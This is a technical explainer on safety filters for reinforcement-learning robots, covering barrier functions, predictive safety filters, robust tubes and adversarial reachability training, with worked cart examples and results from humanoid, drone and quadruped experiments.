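Policies depend on their filters more in some tasks than in others. Kushwaha and Biron also switched off the filter after training policies with both a filter and a penalty on its corrections. Their simulated quadrotors then broke a protected limit in at most 2.1% of episodes on any task. On two cart-pole tasks, the rate rose from zero with the filter to 15% and 30% without it.

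### Obstacles, stairs and heavy loads

The G1's policy is a network with three hidden layers that sets target positions for the 12 leg joints 50 times a second. For obstacle avoidance, Yang and colleagues' barrier function models the robot and each obstacle as upright cylinders and measures the gap between them. For stairs, it measures the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the next riser, to keep the foot from rushing forward and catching its toe. On stairs, the policy has no terrain data and relies on measurements of the robot's joints and body motion. The critic, used only during training, also receives a height map of the ground.

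The team transferred the policies to the robot without further training. A camera located the obstacles, and the robot avoided them even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed steps made from wooden pallets, with 14 cm risers, and outdoor concrete stairs with risers of 14 and 15 cm. The most demanding test used 30 cm risers. The robot went up and down them with the policy trained using CBF-RL, but it caught its feet on a riser and stumbled with a policy trained without the barrier terms.

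Yang and colleagues do not give the number of attempts or falls, so these tests show that the robot can do such things but not how reliably. They also did not run the physical robot with the filter on, so we don't know how much worse, if at all, it performs without the filter.

Dang and colleagues applied the same training method to balance. Their barrier function uses the capture point, the place on the ground where the robot would have to support its weight to come to rest without another step. In a simple pendulum model, a robot whose centre of mass is 0.7 m high and moves at 0.5 m/s has its capture point 13 cm ahead of the centre of mass. The function's value decreases as this point, adjusted for the load, moves away from the feet and the places where they will land next.

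In simulation with 10 kg on each arm, the barrier reduced the error in sideways velocity from 0.26 to 0.14 m/s. In separate tests, the robot withstood one-second pushes of 130 N from every direction tested, compared with 110 N for a policy trained without the barrier. However, it followed walking commands less accurately when forces pulled at its wrists. Dang and colleagues state that the barrier does not guarantee the deployed robot's safety. The filter was approximate even in training, because they limited each correction to about 30% of the movement the policy proposed.

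### Why a valid barrier function is hard to find

Distance worked as a barrier function at the wall because the controller could change the speed at once. The cart from the first example can only brake, at up to 4 m/s². Its distance $z$ changes at the rate $-v$ whatever the brakes are doing at that instant, so the condition on $\dot h$ contains no action for a filter to correct. A common remedy is to include the speed in the function:

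$$h=\alpha z-v$$

Braking now raises $h$ immediately, but the function may still be invalid. At the edge of its set, where $v=\alpha z$, the cart has to brake at $\alpha^2z$ to stay inside. With $\alpha=0.8$, the function allows a speed of 12 m/s at 15 m from the wall, although the cart needs 18 m to stop. With $\alpha=0.5$, the brakes are strong enough anywhere within 16 m, but the function limits the cart to 5 m/s at 10 m, where 8.94 m/s would be safe. The function $h=z-v^2/8$, the distance left over after full braking, is valid everywhere and allows every safe state. Finding it requires a formula for the stopping distance, which nobody has for a walking robot.

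Yang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by writing barrier functions for simplified models, such as a body or a foot that can change its velocity instantly. A low decay rate makes the simplification less risky, because the robot that approaches the wall at 1 m/s from 2 m away has to slow down by only 0.5 m/s every second. The theorem applies only to the simplified model, and only training and testing can show whether the legs follow that model closely enough.

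Cheng and colleagues also assumed they already had a valid safe set. In principle, the safety value function from the quadrotor experiments provides one, since it is a barrier function for the maximal safe set wherever it is smooth. A learned safety critic can approximate this function for robots too complex for a grid.

Kushwaha and Biron describe a simulation in which an unsuitable barrier failed to keep a robot inside a corridor. The robot could push only in the direction it was facing, so it had to turn before it could push away from a wall, but the filter checked only one step ahead. On 10.6% of steps, the quadratic program had to violate its own condition. The robot left the corridor in 26% of episodes, compared with 16% for a learner that had a cost budget and no filter. A larger safety margin did not help, because the robot still had no single action that would satisfy the condition.

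Errors in the model can also invalidate a barrier. Kushwaha and Biron fitted a Koopman model, which describes the state by many additional features chosen to change almost linearly from one step to the next. They tightened the barrier condition by a margin that covered 95% of the model's errors in their data. For policies trained to fly a quadrotor along a three-dimensional path, the same margin covered a median of only 31% of the errors. The data came from an existing policy whose actions varied little at random, so the fit could not separate each motor's effect from the policy's usual pattern of actions. On a quadrotor task, it gave one motor's effect the wrong sign. Collecting data with more random actions raised the coverage on the path-following task to 93%.

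This analysis replaces the one in an earlier version of the paper, *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor Critic Reinforcement Learning*. The safety theorems in that version assumed that the calibration data would still represent the robot's behaviour after the policy changed. After an audit, Kushwaha and Biron withdrew those theorems, along with a claim of zero violations on the cart-pole and a reported 96.8% reduction on the quadrotor.

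An accurate model of the undisturbed robot is not enough either. When the filter used the simulator's own equations but the quadrotor was made 5% heavier, it broke the altitude limit in every episode of the three-dimensional tasks. Its thrust could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover, and the extra weight used up half of that margin.

A robust barrier function would allow for the extra weight in advance, but a fixed bound on the disturbance can also rule out too much. Suppose a robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s has to withstand gusts that push it towards a wall at 1.7 m/s for one second. If the filter assumes that such a gust can last forever, no distance from the wall is safe. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, therefore limit the total effort of the disturbance over time. Their barrier function is based on the least effort that would cause a failure while the robot follows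 a given fallback policy:

$$J(x)=\min_{d}\int_0^T\ell(d_t)\,dt$$

Here $T$ is the moment of failure and $\ell$ measures the effort per second. Suppose $\ell$ is the squared speed of the push and the fallback policy backs away at 0.5 m/s. From 2 m, the push that causes a collision with the least effort is 1 m/s for four seconds, a total effort of 4. In general, $J$ is twice the distance to the wall. If the designer allows for a total effort of 3, the fallback policy has to take over at 1.5 m. The one-second gust has an effort of 2.89 and moves the retreating robot only 1.2 m closer, so the robot does not hit the wall.

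So and colleagues prove that $J(x)-D$ is a barrier function for the undisturbed robot, where $D$ is now the permitted total effort. They also prove that filters based on it protect the robot against any disturbance whose effort stays below $D$. For complex robots, they approximate $J$ with reinforcement learning. An adversary learns to cause failures with as little effort as possible, while the fallback policy learns to maximize the effort required.

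So and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a crowd of faster-moving agents. It combined safety and progress better than a learned robust value function with a fixed disturbance bound, which either allowed too many collisions or held the robot back, depending on the bound. It also performed best on a real Unitree Go2 quadruped that had to pass four waypoints while a small drone kept turning towards it. They caution that their proofs apply to the exact function $J$ and do not automatically extend to the learned approximation.

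## Predictive filters that plan an escape at every step

At every step, a predictive filter uses a model to check whether the robot, after taking the proposed action, could still reach a state from which it can stay safe indefinitely. The designer has to supply only a small set of these states in advance, such as standing still or hovering. This takes much less preparation than a barrier function, which has to be valid throughout its safe set before the robot starts to move.

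### Simulating one escape

The simplest version is model predictive shielding, which Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, introduced for robots with a known model and no disturbance. At each step:

1. The computer simulates the action that the task policy proposes.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback policy for up to $N$ steps.
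3. If this rollout reaches the known safe set without a failure on the way, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the fallback action.

For the cart in front of the wall, the known safe states are those in which it stands still. The fallback policy is again full braking at 4 m/s², which the worst disturbance of 1 m/s² reduces to 3 m/s². The table shows two proposals for a cart that is 10 m from the wall and moving at 7 m/s.

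| Proposed action | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast for 0.1 s | 7.1 m/s | 9.30 m | 8.40 m | accepted |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.5 s | 8.5 m/s | 6.13 m | 12.04 m | rejected |

The worst disturbance is obvious here but not for a walking robot, so a later method runs its rollouts against a learned adversary. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends Bastani's method to random disturbances.

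Bastani builds the fallback policy from two parts. A recovery policy is meant to bring the robot to rest, for example by slowing a running robot until it stands upright, and a linear controller then keeps it there. Reinforcement learning can train the recovery policy. The filter tests this policy in simulation before relying on it, so only the linear controller needs a proof in advance, covering a small region around the resting state. If the computer runs out of time during a check, it can treat the check as failed, since the previous check has already shown that the fallback policy works from the current state.

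*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns the fallback policy, then trains the task policy through a differentiable layer that permits only actions from which the fallback can recover. In its experiments, a unicycle and a quadrotor stayed safe in every run. The quadrotor has ten state variables, too many for a grid-based method. The safety guarantee requires an exact model without random disturbances.

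### Optimising the whole plan

Full braking is often a stronger response than the situation requires, so Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018, *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*) search for the escape plan that interferes least with the task. Their predictive safety filter adapts model predictive control (MPC), which was first used in the 1970s on slow-moving chemical plants (Elnagdi, 2026, *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*). An MPC controller uses a model to plan the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new state.

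Ordinary MPC chooses the plan that does the task best. The filter leaves the task to the learned policy and only asks for a first action close to the one that policy proposed:

$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}}\ \|u_0-u_{\text{task}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\notin F,\quad u_i\in U,\quad x_N\in S_f$$

Here $x_0$ is the current state, $U$ contains the actions the motors can produce, and $S_f$ is the known safe set. If some escape plan begins with the proposed action, the minimum is zero and the filter passes the action unchanged. When the cart's policy proposes to accelerate for half a second, a shield brakes at the full 4 m/s². A predictive filter that allows for the same disturbance brakes at 2.35 m/s², which is just enough to let the cart stop in time afterwards.

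If the filter finds no plan at the next step, the robot can still follow the previous one, because the remaining $N-1$ actions lead to the safe set. The filter can search again with a horizon of $N-1$, where at least one solution exists, and keep shortening the horizon until the robot arrives. The controller for the safe set then takes over. One successful plan at the start is enough to keep the robot safe forever, provided that the model is exact. If the controller also keeps the robot inside $S_f$, adding one of its actions to the end of the old plan gives a new plan of full length, so the problem always has a solution, which control engineers call recursive feasibility.

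### Leaving room for disturbances

A disturbance breaks this argument, because the robot does not arrive exactly where the plan predicted, and the rest of the plan then starts from the wrong state. Tube methods surround the planned trajectory with a tube that contains every state the disturbance could lead to. If $X_i$ is the cross-section of the tube after $i$ steps and $W$ contains all possible errors of the model in one step, the filter requires

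$$X_{i+1}\supseteq\{f(x,u_i)+w:\ x\in X_i,\ w\in W\},\qquad X_i\cap F=\emptyset,\qquad X_N\subseteq S_f.$$

Without corrections, the tube soon becomes too wide to be useful. A disturbance of 1 m/s² can move the cart 2 m away from its planned position within two seconds. In practice the robot would measure the deviation and steer back, so designers usually include a tracking controller in the calculation. The plan must then reserve part of the actuators' range for this controller. The cart's plan, for instance, may use only 3 m/s² of braking, so that the remaining 1 m/s² is available to cancel the disturbance.

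Wabersich and Zeilinger obtain the same effect without computing the tube's shape. They multiply every limit that applies $i$ steps ahead by $1-\epsilon_i$, where

$$\epsilon_0=0,\qquad \epsilon_{i+1}=\epsilon_i+\epsilon\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ allows for the error of a single step, and $\rho<1$ describes how fast a tracking controller could shrink the squared deviation from the plan. After the robot moves one step, a point that was $i+1$ steps ahead is $i$ steps ahead, so its limit relaxes by $\epsilon\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}$. The old plan needs this much room to absorb the error of that step, because the tracking controller would have reduced the error by the factor $\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}$ by the time the robot reaches that point.

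The test used a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180° without passing 185°. Each escape plan had 20 steps and ended with the pendulum near its hanging position. With $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\rho=0.99$, the upper limit fell from 185° to 181.3° one step ahead and to 114° at the end of the plan. A 58-step plan would have had no permitted states left. The pendulum reached the top after eight episodes, or 30 seconds of experience, without breaking a limit, whereas the same learner broke limits without the filter. Because the filter's model came from data, the guarantee is probabilistic. The filter also rejects plans that pass through states where the model is too uncertain.

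### Drones trained with and without the filter

A designer can add such a filter to a finished policy or use it during training as well. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) compared the two approaches on a Crazyflie 2.0 drone, using PPO and a tube-based filter. To train with the filter, they had it correct every action, subtracted $\alpha\|u_{\text{task}}-u_{\text{safe}}\|^2$ from the reward for each correction, and began each episode in a state from which the filter could find an escape plan. They restricted the starting states because a drone can start within its limits and still be moving too fast to stay there.

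PPO learns from the action the policy proposed and the outcome of the corrected action, so the filter is in effect part of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with making the filter a differentiable part of the policy.

The simulated drone had 12 state variables and had to fly a figure eight in five seconds. The filter planned 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure eight, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would have exceeded them. The highest possible return was 250. The team trained each policy with five random seeds and tested it from 100 starting states. "Jerkiness" in the table measures how fast the motor commands changed.

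| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness with filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, $\alpha=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, $\alpha=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |

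When the filter is added only after training, the policy keeps trying to enter regions the filter blocks, and its return falls from 222 to 200. Training with the filter recovers much of that loss. However, training with a simple penalty for violations recovers almost as much, and the remaining difference of 2% is small compared with the standard deviation of about 14 points. The filter's clearest benefit is that it almost eliminated violations during training. The few that remained occurred because the team had softened the limits so that the optimisation always had a solution. No policy broke a limit when tested with the filter on.

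Every policy broke limits when the filter was turned off. The policy with $\alpha=1$ could hardly fly the figure because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. Policies trained with a larger penalty kept their average return but still broke limits. The humanoid policies trained behind barrier functions similarly depended on their filter.

Training with all three changes took about five times as long per step as standard training. Policies trained with the filter and safe starting states needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, so on a computer they still took roughly twice as long. On a physical drone, where each step takes real flying time, the saving in steps would matter more. A proof by Oh and colleagues shows that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the performance that training can eventually reach.

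The team then trained policies in a more realistic simulator and flew each one five times on a real Crazyflie, which had to complete two figure eights in 15 seconds. The average return, out of a possible 375, was 263.5 for the policy without filter or penalty, 311.7 with a violation penalty of 1, and 316.1 with all three changes and $\alpha=1$. The filter-trained policy's return was 20% higher than the first policy's and 1.4% higher than the second's, but its commands were jerkier than the second's. During training, these three policies broke limits on 47.7%, 14.3% and 6.3% of steps, respectively.

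The real flights also show how hard it is to choose $W$. The largest model error the team measured was 0.127, but there were many outliers, and covering them all would have made the filter more restrictive. They instead used a bound of 0.052, three standard deviations above the mean error, so the robust guarantee does not cover the largest errors they measured.

### Short horizons and larger safe sets

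A predictive filter can also be too cautious because its plans are too short. If the cart's escape plan can last at most one second, no plan can guarantee that the cart will stop from a speed above 3 m/s, so the filter would enforce that speed limit even a kilometre from the wall. The designer can lengthen the horizon, which takes more computing time, or enlarge the set of states in which the plan must end.

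Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, applied such a filter to a 1:28-scale car on a track 80 cm wide. The filter ran 80 times a second and planned 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead. Each escape plan had to bring the car close enough to the centre line, facing forwards at roughly a set speed, for a linear controller to keep it on the track. The plan did not have to stop the car. The team computed an ellipsoid of such states that was valid for 21 curvatures. They then searched for counterexamples in the full model, starting from 1,000 random points, and found none.

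A human driver with a joystick deliberately failed to steer around corners and swerved towards the wall, but the filter kept the car on the track. The team also trained a neural network to imitate an MPC racing controller. In the first training round, the filter often had to stop the network from cutting corners. A few rounds later, major corrections were rare.

The guarantee is incomplete here too. The computed set is valid while the curvature is constant, but not where a bend begins or ends. The track limits were also soft constraints, so a plan could break them, with a high penalty, if there was no better solution.

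*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses another source of caution, a fallback policy that ignores the task. Its method plans a recovery over a short horizon and uses a learned value function to favour recoveries that also help the robot reach its goal.

### When planning takes too long

At 80 Hz, the racing car's computer has 12.5 milliseconds for each plan. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that estimating the robot's state and sending the commands must fit into the same interval. A trained policy needs only one pass through a network, so adding a predictive filter loses some of the speed that reinforcement learning provides.

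Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, reduced this problem on a Unitree Go2 quadruped by filtering its footsteps instead of its motor commands. A learned policy runs 50 times a second and turns desired footholds into joint positions. The filter runs three times a second and simulates the next five footsteps with a full physics model. If it predicts a collision, it draws 512 random variations of the footsteps and moves any footholds that lie on an obstacle to free ground. It then simulates the variations and averages them, giving more weight to those that scored well. It repeats this process for several rounds while the robot keeps walking on the old footholds.

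In simulated clutter, this led to fewer contacts with obstacles than filters based on barrier functions or reachability, both of which treated the quadruped as a simple wheeled vehicle. More computation did not always help, as the results for one version of the search show:

| Rounds of search | Plans with a predicted violation | Time steps with actual contact | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 130 ms |
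| 3 | 9.1 | 28.6 | 259 ms |
| 6 | 6.5 | 45.8 | 639 ms |

Six rounds produced the best plans but also the most contacts, because the plans were out of date when they arrived. A robot walking at 0.5 m/s moves 32 cm in 639 milliseconds. Most contacts came from swinging legs and from extra steps the policy took between the planned ones, and filtering footholds cannot prevent these.

All runs on the real Go2 succeeded, with an external computer doing the planning and the obstacle positions known in advance. But Shirwatkar and colleagues give no safety guarantee. Their plans do not have to end in a known safe set, and collisions only lower a plan's score, so the recursive argument does not apply.

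Another way to save time is to plan before the robot runs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) use offline MPC computations to determine which combinations of state and action are safe. For the cart at 10 m and 7 m/s, for example, the computations would show that an action lasting half a second must brake by at least 2.35 m/s². During training and operation, the filter moves each proposed action to the nearest one in this precomputed safe set. They tested the method on a nonlinear laboratory device with one degree of freedom, and the learner explored safely and converged on the physical hardware. A device this simple has few combinations to cover, but if the computation has to cover a grid of states, it will grow exponentially, as it does for the Isaacs equation.

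Learning can also replace part of the optimisation. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a quadratic program as the filter but learns its coefficients by reinforcement learning. The program's structure still allows a formal check of the learned filter, and in numerical tests the filter needed less computation per step than conventional predictive filters. Elnagdi replaces the solver with a network that adjusts actions according to a learned estimate of risk. The robot then no longer has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, but its safety depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

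### When the model is wrong

A predictive filter can fail abruptly if the model is wrong. Suppose an unexpectedly strong disturbance leaves the cart 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s. A guaranteed stop needs 10.67 m, so no plan satisfies the constraints and the optimisation returns no action. Yet full braking would stop the cart within 8 m if the disturbance ceased. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second optimisation problem for such cases. This second problem lets a plan break the limits at a penalty, so it always has a solution, and it steers the system back towards states in which the original filter works.

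Other methods reduce the need for an accurate model. Gronauer and Schmoeller da Roza (2024) learn an ensemble of models from data recorded with a safe controller and use tube-based MPC to correct the learner's actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses rollouts like Bastani's, but predicts a region of possible states at each step instead of a single state. The filter allows an action if the fallback policy returns the robot to the safe set with high probability.

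A disturbance bound that is wide enough at the start may make the filter needlessly strict later. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues, 2026) therefore refines the disturbance model during flight, as in the earlier quadrotor experiments, but predicts the reachable states online instead of solving a game over a grid. It represents these states as zonotopes, symmetric shapes with flat faces that a computer can propagate quickly. A real drone learned with this method while flying through a canyon under unknown disturbances, and the filter became less restrictive without compromising the drone's safety.

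## Learning the worst case by adversarial training: a simulated car and a quadruped

A predictive filter has to test its escape plans against the worst disturbance. For a walking robot, the worst push depends on the position and speed of every joint, and no grid can cover all the combinations. In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023) used deep reinforcement learning instead of a grid. One network learns to keep the robot safe while another learns to make it fail. They tested the method on a simulated car simple enough for a grid solution, and later work applied it to real quadrupeds with 36 state variables.

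### A discount that makes learning converge

Without a disturbance, the Isaacs equation from the quadrotor experiments reads

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

A critic network that learns $V$ by repeatedly computing the right-hand side from its own estimates and moving towards the result can settle on a false solution of the equation. Suppose a robot is standing still with a margin of 1, and the untrained network estimates $V$ as −5. The right-hand side is $\min\{1,-5\}=-5$, so the update changes nothing. A grid solver avoids this by starting from $V=g$, but a network starts from random weights.

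Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved the problem with a discount:

$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,g(x)+\gamma\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, each update shrinks the error in the standing robot's estimate by a tenth, so the estimate rises from −5 to $0.1\cdot1+0.9\cdot(-5)=-4.4$, then to −3.86, and eventually to the correct value of 1.

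The same happens in general. Take two estimates of $V$ that differ by at most $e$ in any state. Neither choosing the best action nor taking the minimum with the same margin can increase the difference, and the factor $\gamma$ then reduces it to at most $\gamma e$. The update is therefore a contraction, which means it has exactly one solution and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. With $\gamma=0.9$, it takes 44 updates of every state to reduce the error to 1% of its initial size.

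*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. A danger many steps ahead therefore counts for less, which makes the values too optimistic. If the cart is 10 m from the wall and moving at 9 m/s, full braking would stop it 12.5 cm past the wall's face, so the true value is −0.125 m. With ten steps a second and $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted value is about +5 m, and a filter would classify the cart as safe. With $\gamma=0.999$, the value is −0.04 m, which has the right sign, but reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes about 4,600 updates.

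The solution approaches the undiscounted value as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the discount as ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different update that is meant to converge without changing which states count as safe. In numerical experiments, the boundary it found agreed with a conventional solver's.

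Fisac and colleagues compared the results of their equation with analytic and numerical solutions. They then used it to learn safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, three times the practical limit for grid-based methods.

### Learning from margins, failure labels or the equation itself

To choose between actions, the critic needs a value $Q(x,u)$ for each action, meaning the value of the state to which it leads. Q-learning estimates this from recorded steps. If an action led to a state $x'$ with margin $g'$, the critic's target is

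$$y=(1-\gamma)\,g'+\gamma\min\Big\{g',\ \max_{u'}Q(x',u')\Big\}.$$

Suppose the new margin is 0.4, the best action from there has an estimated value of −0.2, and $\gamma=0.9$. The target is then

$$y=0.1\cdot0.4+0.9\cdot(-0.2)=-0.14.$$

The target is negative even though the robot's new state is still some distance from failure, so the critic learns to rate the action as dangerous before the robot fails.

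A critic could also learn from failure labels alone, for example a reward of −1 for a fall and 0 for everything else. The step above would then earn 0, the same as a step taken far from any danger. The critic could learn about danger only from recorded falls, and discounting would shrink the penalty at earlier steps. With $\gamma=0.9$, an unavoidable fall has a value of −0.12 when it is 20 steps away and −0.005 when it is 50 steps away. It is hard to choose a threshold between these values and zero at which a filter should intervene. A margin gives every step a graded signal and a natural threshold at zero, apart from the error that the discount introduces.

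DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, trains a network $V(x,t)$ to satisfy the continuous-time inequality from the quadrotor experiments. At randomly chosen states and times, the algorithm computes the network's derivatives and penalises any difference between the inequality's two sides. Another penalty ties the network to the margin $g$ at the end of the time horizon. The method is self-supervised, because the training signal comes from the inequality and not from recorded steps. It suits a car or a drone whose equations of motion are known, but it needs accurate derivatives of $V$ and a way to compute the best action and worst disturbance from $f$. A walking robot's motion changes abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground, and its physics simulator provides no convenient formula for $f$. Q-learning can still be used there, because it needs only the simulator's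 output.

Once Q-learning has produced a critic, the simplest filter allows a proposed action if $Q(x,u)\ge\epsilon$ for a small threshold $\epsilon$, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. During operation, this requires no model and only a few passes through a network. The Q-CBF, described in the next section, uses such a critic to correct actions gradually. Like any learned monitor, the critic comes without a guarantee. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that these critics also need many samples and can forget what they learned earlier, which makes it hard to guarantee safety while a robot is still learning.

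### Training a safety policy against an opponent

ISAACS stands for Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety. It adds the disturbance to the discounted equation:

$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,g(x)+\gamma\max_{\pi_u}\min_{\pi_d}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big\{g(x),\ V(f(x,u,d))\big\}\Big]$$

The policy $\pi_u$ controls the robot and $\pi_d$ controls the disturbance. The expectation is needed because both policies choose their actions partly at random during training. A shared critic estimates $Q(x,u,d)$, the value after the robot takes action $u$ and the disturbance takes action $d$ in state $x$. Training uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored steps and gives both policies a bonus for varied actions so that they keep exploring. The bonus gradually shrinks.

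Hsu and colleagues first trained the safety policy without a disturbance, then trained a disturbance policy to attack it. After that, the two learned together:

1. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a starting state and an opponent. The opponent comes from a leaderboard of disturbance policies from earlier stages of training, and those with more wins are more likely to play.
2. The two policies play in the simulator, which stores every state, both actions and the resulting margin.
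3. The critic learns from the target $y=(1-\gamma)g'+\gamma\min\{g',Q(x',u',d')\}$, with both next actions drawn from the current policies.
4. The disturbance network changes to lower the critic's values, and the safety network changes to raise them. The safety network updates less often than the other two.
5. From time to time, the current policies join the leaderboards and play against all the opponents there. If a leaderboard is full, its worst policy drops out.

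Updating the safety policy more slowly gives the disturbance time to adapt to each version, which matches the order of play in the Isaacs equation. The leaderboard stops the safety policy from specialising against the latest opponent and losing its defence against older ones.

Unlike the adversaries that trained walking policies, this disturbance is rewarded for slowing the robot down or spoiling its gait only if that brings the robot closer to failure. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the discounted equation for robots whose motion is partly random. The equation averages over the possible next states, which can still hide rare dangers. If the next value is 0.4 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −0.2 in the other, the average is 0.3994, so the danger barely affects it. For the policy to withstand rare events, the designer has to include them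 in the disturbance.

### Checking the learned policy against every disturbance

A trained disturbance policy may miss a disturbance that would cause a failure, so a filter that relied on it could accept an unsafe action. During operation, Hsu and colleagues therefore use the learned safety policy only as a suggestion and check it against every disturbance in $D$.

For each action that the task policy proposes, the computer simulates that action and then $H$ steps of the safety policy, with no disturbance. It fits a linear controller that steers the robot back to this path whenever it deviates. It then calculates the forward-reachable sets, which contain every deviation that the disturbance could cause:

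$$R_{i+1}=A_iR_i\oplus B_iD\oplus E_i$$

Here $A_i$ describes how the controller changes an existing deviation, $B_iD$ contains the new deviations that a disturbance can cause in one step, and $E_i$ covers the error of the linear approximation. The symbol $\oplus$ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other.

Suppose the controller halves any deviation at each step and the disturbance then adds at most 0.1 m. The robot can be up to 0.1 m from its path after one step, 0.15 m after two, 0.175 m after three, and never more than 0.2 m. If the path passes 0.16 m from an obstacle at the third step, the check fails. Without the controller, the deviation could reach 5 m after 50 steps.

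The filter accepts the proposed action if none of these reachable sets, enlarged by the robot's footprint, overlaps the failure set and the linear controller stays within the motors' limits. If a later check fails, the robot follows the last path that passed, using the controller computed for that path. Hsu and colleagues prove that if the check passes, the robot stays safe for the next $H+1$ steps under every disturbance in $D$. A permanent guarantee also requires one of the reachable sets to lie inside a known safe set, as in the predictive filters.

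### The simulated car and its exact solution

The car had five state variables: two for position and one each for speed, heading and steering angle. It drove along a straight road 1.2 m wide with five obstacles, and the disturbance could alter the rate of change of all five variables. The safety margin was the smallest of the car's margins from the road's edges, the obstacles and a sideways heading. The grid solution used for comparison needed about 91 million values, or 0.7 GB, while the learned networks took up 284 KB in total.

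Policies trained without a disturbance, or with random ones, quickly became unsafe as Hsu and colleagues strengthened the attack. The ISAACS policy trained against the strongest disturbance came close to the exact solution, but under the true worst disturbance it failed from 10.4% of the states in which the exact policy stayed safe. The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%, so most of its errors were cautious. The learned disturbance missed 12% of the states from which the safety policy failed in the true worst case.

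The team then added filters to a task policy and attacked the car with the exact worst disturbance. They started the car from 395 states where the task policy alone failed but the learned safety policy could keep the car safe.

| How the filter checks an action | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| Sign of the critic's value | 94% |
| Rollout against the learned disturbance | 99% |
| Critic's value with a threshold of 0.05 | 100% |
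| Forward-reachable sets over 50 steps | 100% |

The critic's threshold needed manual tuning, which would be difficult for a robot without an exact solution to compare against. The forward-reachable sets come with a proof, but in the experiment the team allowed for the linear approximation's error only by enlarging the disturbance bound by 5%, so the guarantee depends on that allowance being large enough. The sets also made the filter strict, and it intervened about five times as often as the filter based on the exact solution, according to *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024).

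### A quadruped that simulates a game before it acts

In their gameplay filter, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the check against every disturbance with a single simulated match between the learned safety policy and the learned disturbance. This let them filter the actions of two real quadrupeds, a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and a Unitree Go2, using a model of the whole robot. The model's 36 state variables describe the position, orientation and velocity of the body and the angles and speeds of the 12 leg joints.

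A match can cover only a few seconds, so surviving it does not show that the robot will stay safe afterwards. The team therefore trained the policies on a reach-avoid game. To win, the robot has to reach a target set of stable stances without falling on the way. If $\ell(x)$ is non-negative inside the target set, the value satisfies

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max\big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u\min_{d\in D}V(f(x,u,d))\big\}\Big\}.$$

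The inner maximum lets the robot win by being in the target set now or by reaching it later, and the outer minimum makes it lose if it falls before reaching the set.

The robot counts as fallen if any part other than a foot touches the ground. The margin $g$ is the height of the body's lowest corner minus 10 cm or the height of the lowest knee minus 5 cm, whichever is smaller. If those heights are 25 cm and 12 cm, the margin is 7 cm. During training, the adversary could push anywhere on the body, in any direction, with up to 50 N of force.

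In operation, the filter works like model predictive shielding with an opponent:

1. It simulates the task policy's action while the learned adversary pushes the robot.
2. It continues with the safety policy for up to three seconds, still under attack.
3. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling, the real robot follows the task policy. Otherwise the safety policy takes over. Once the robot has reached a stable stance, a simple controller can hold it there.

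A computer beside the robot ran these matches on one processor core and received requests over a wireless link about 3.5 times a second. Each decision covered several control steps.

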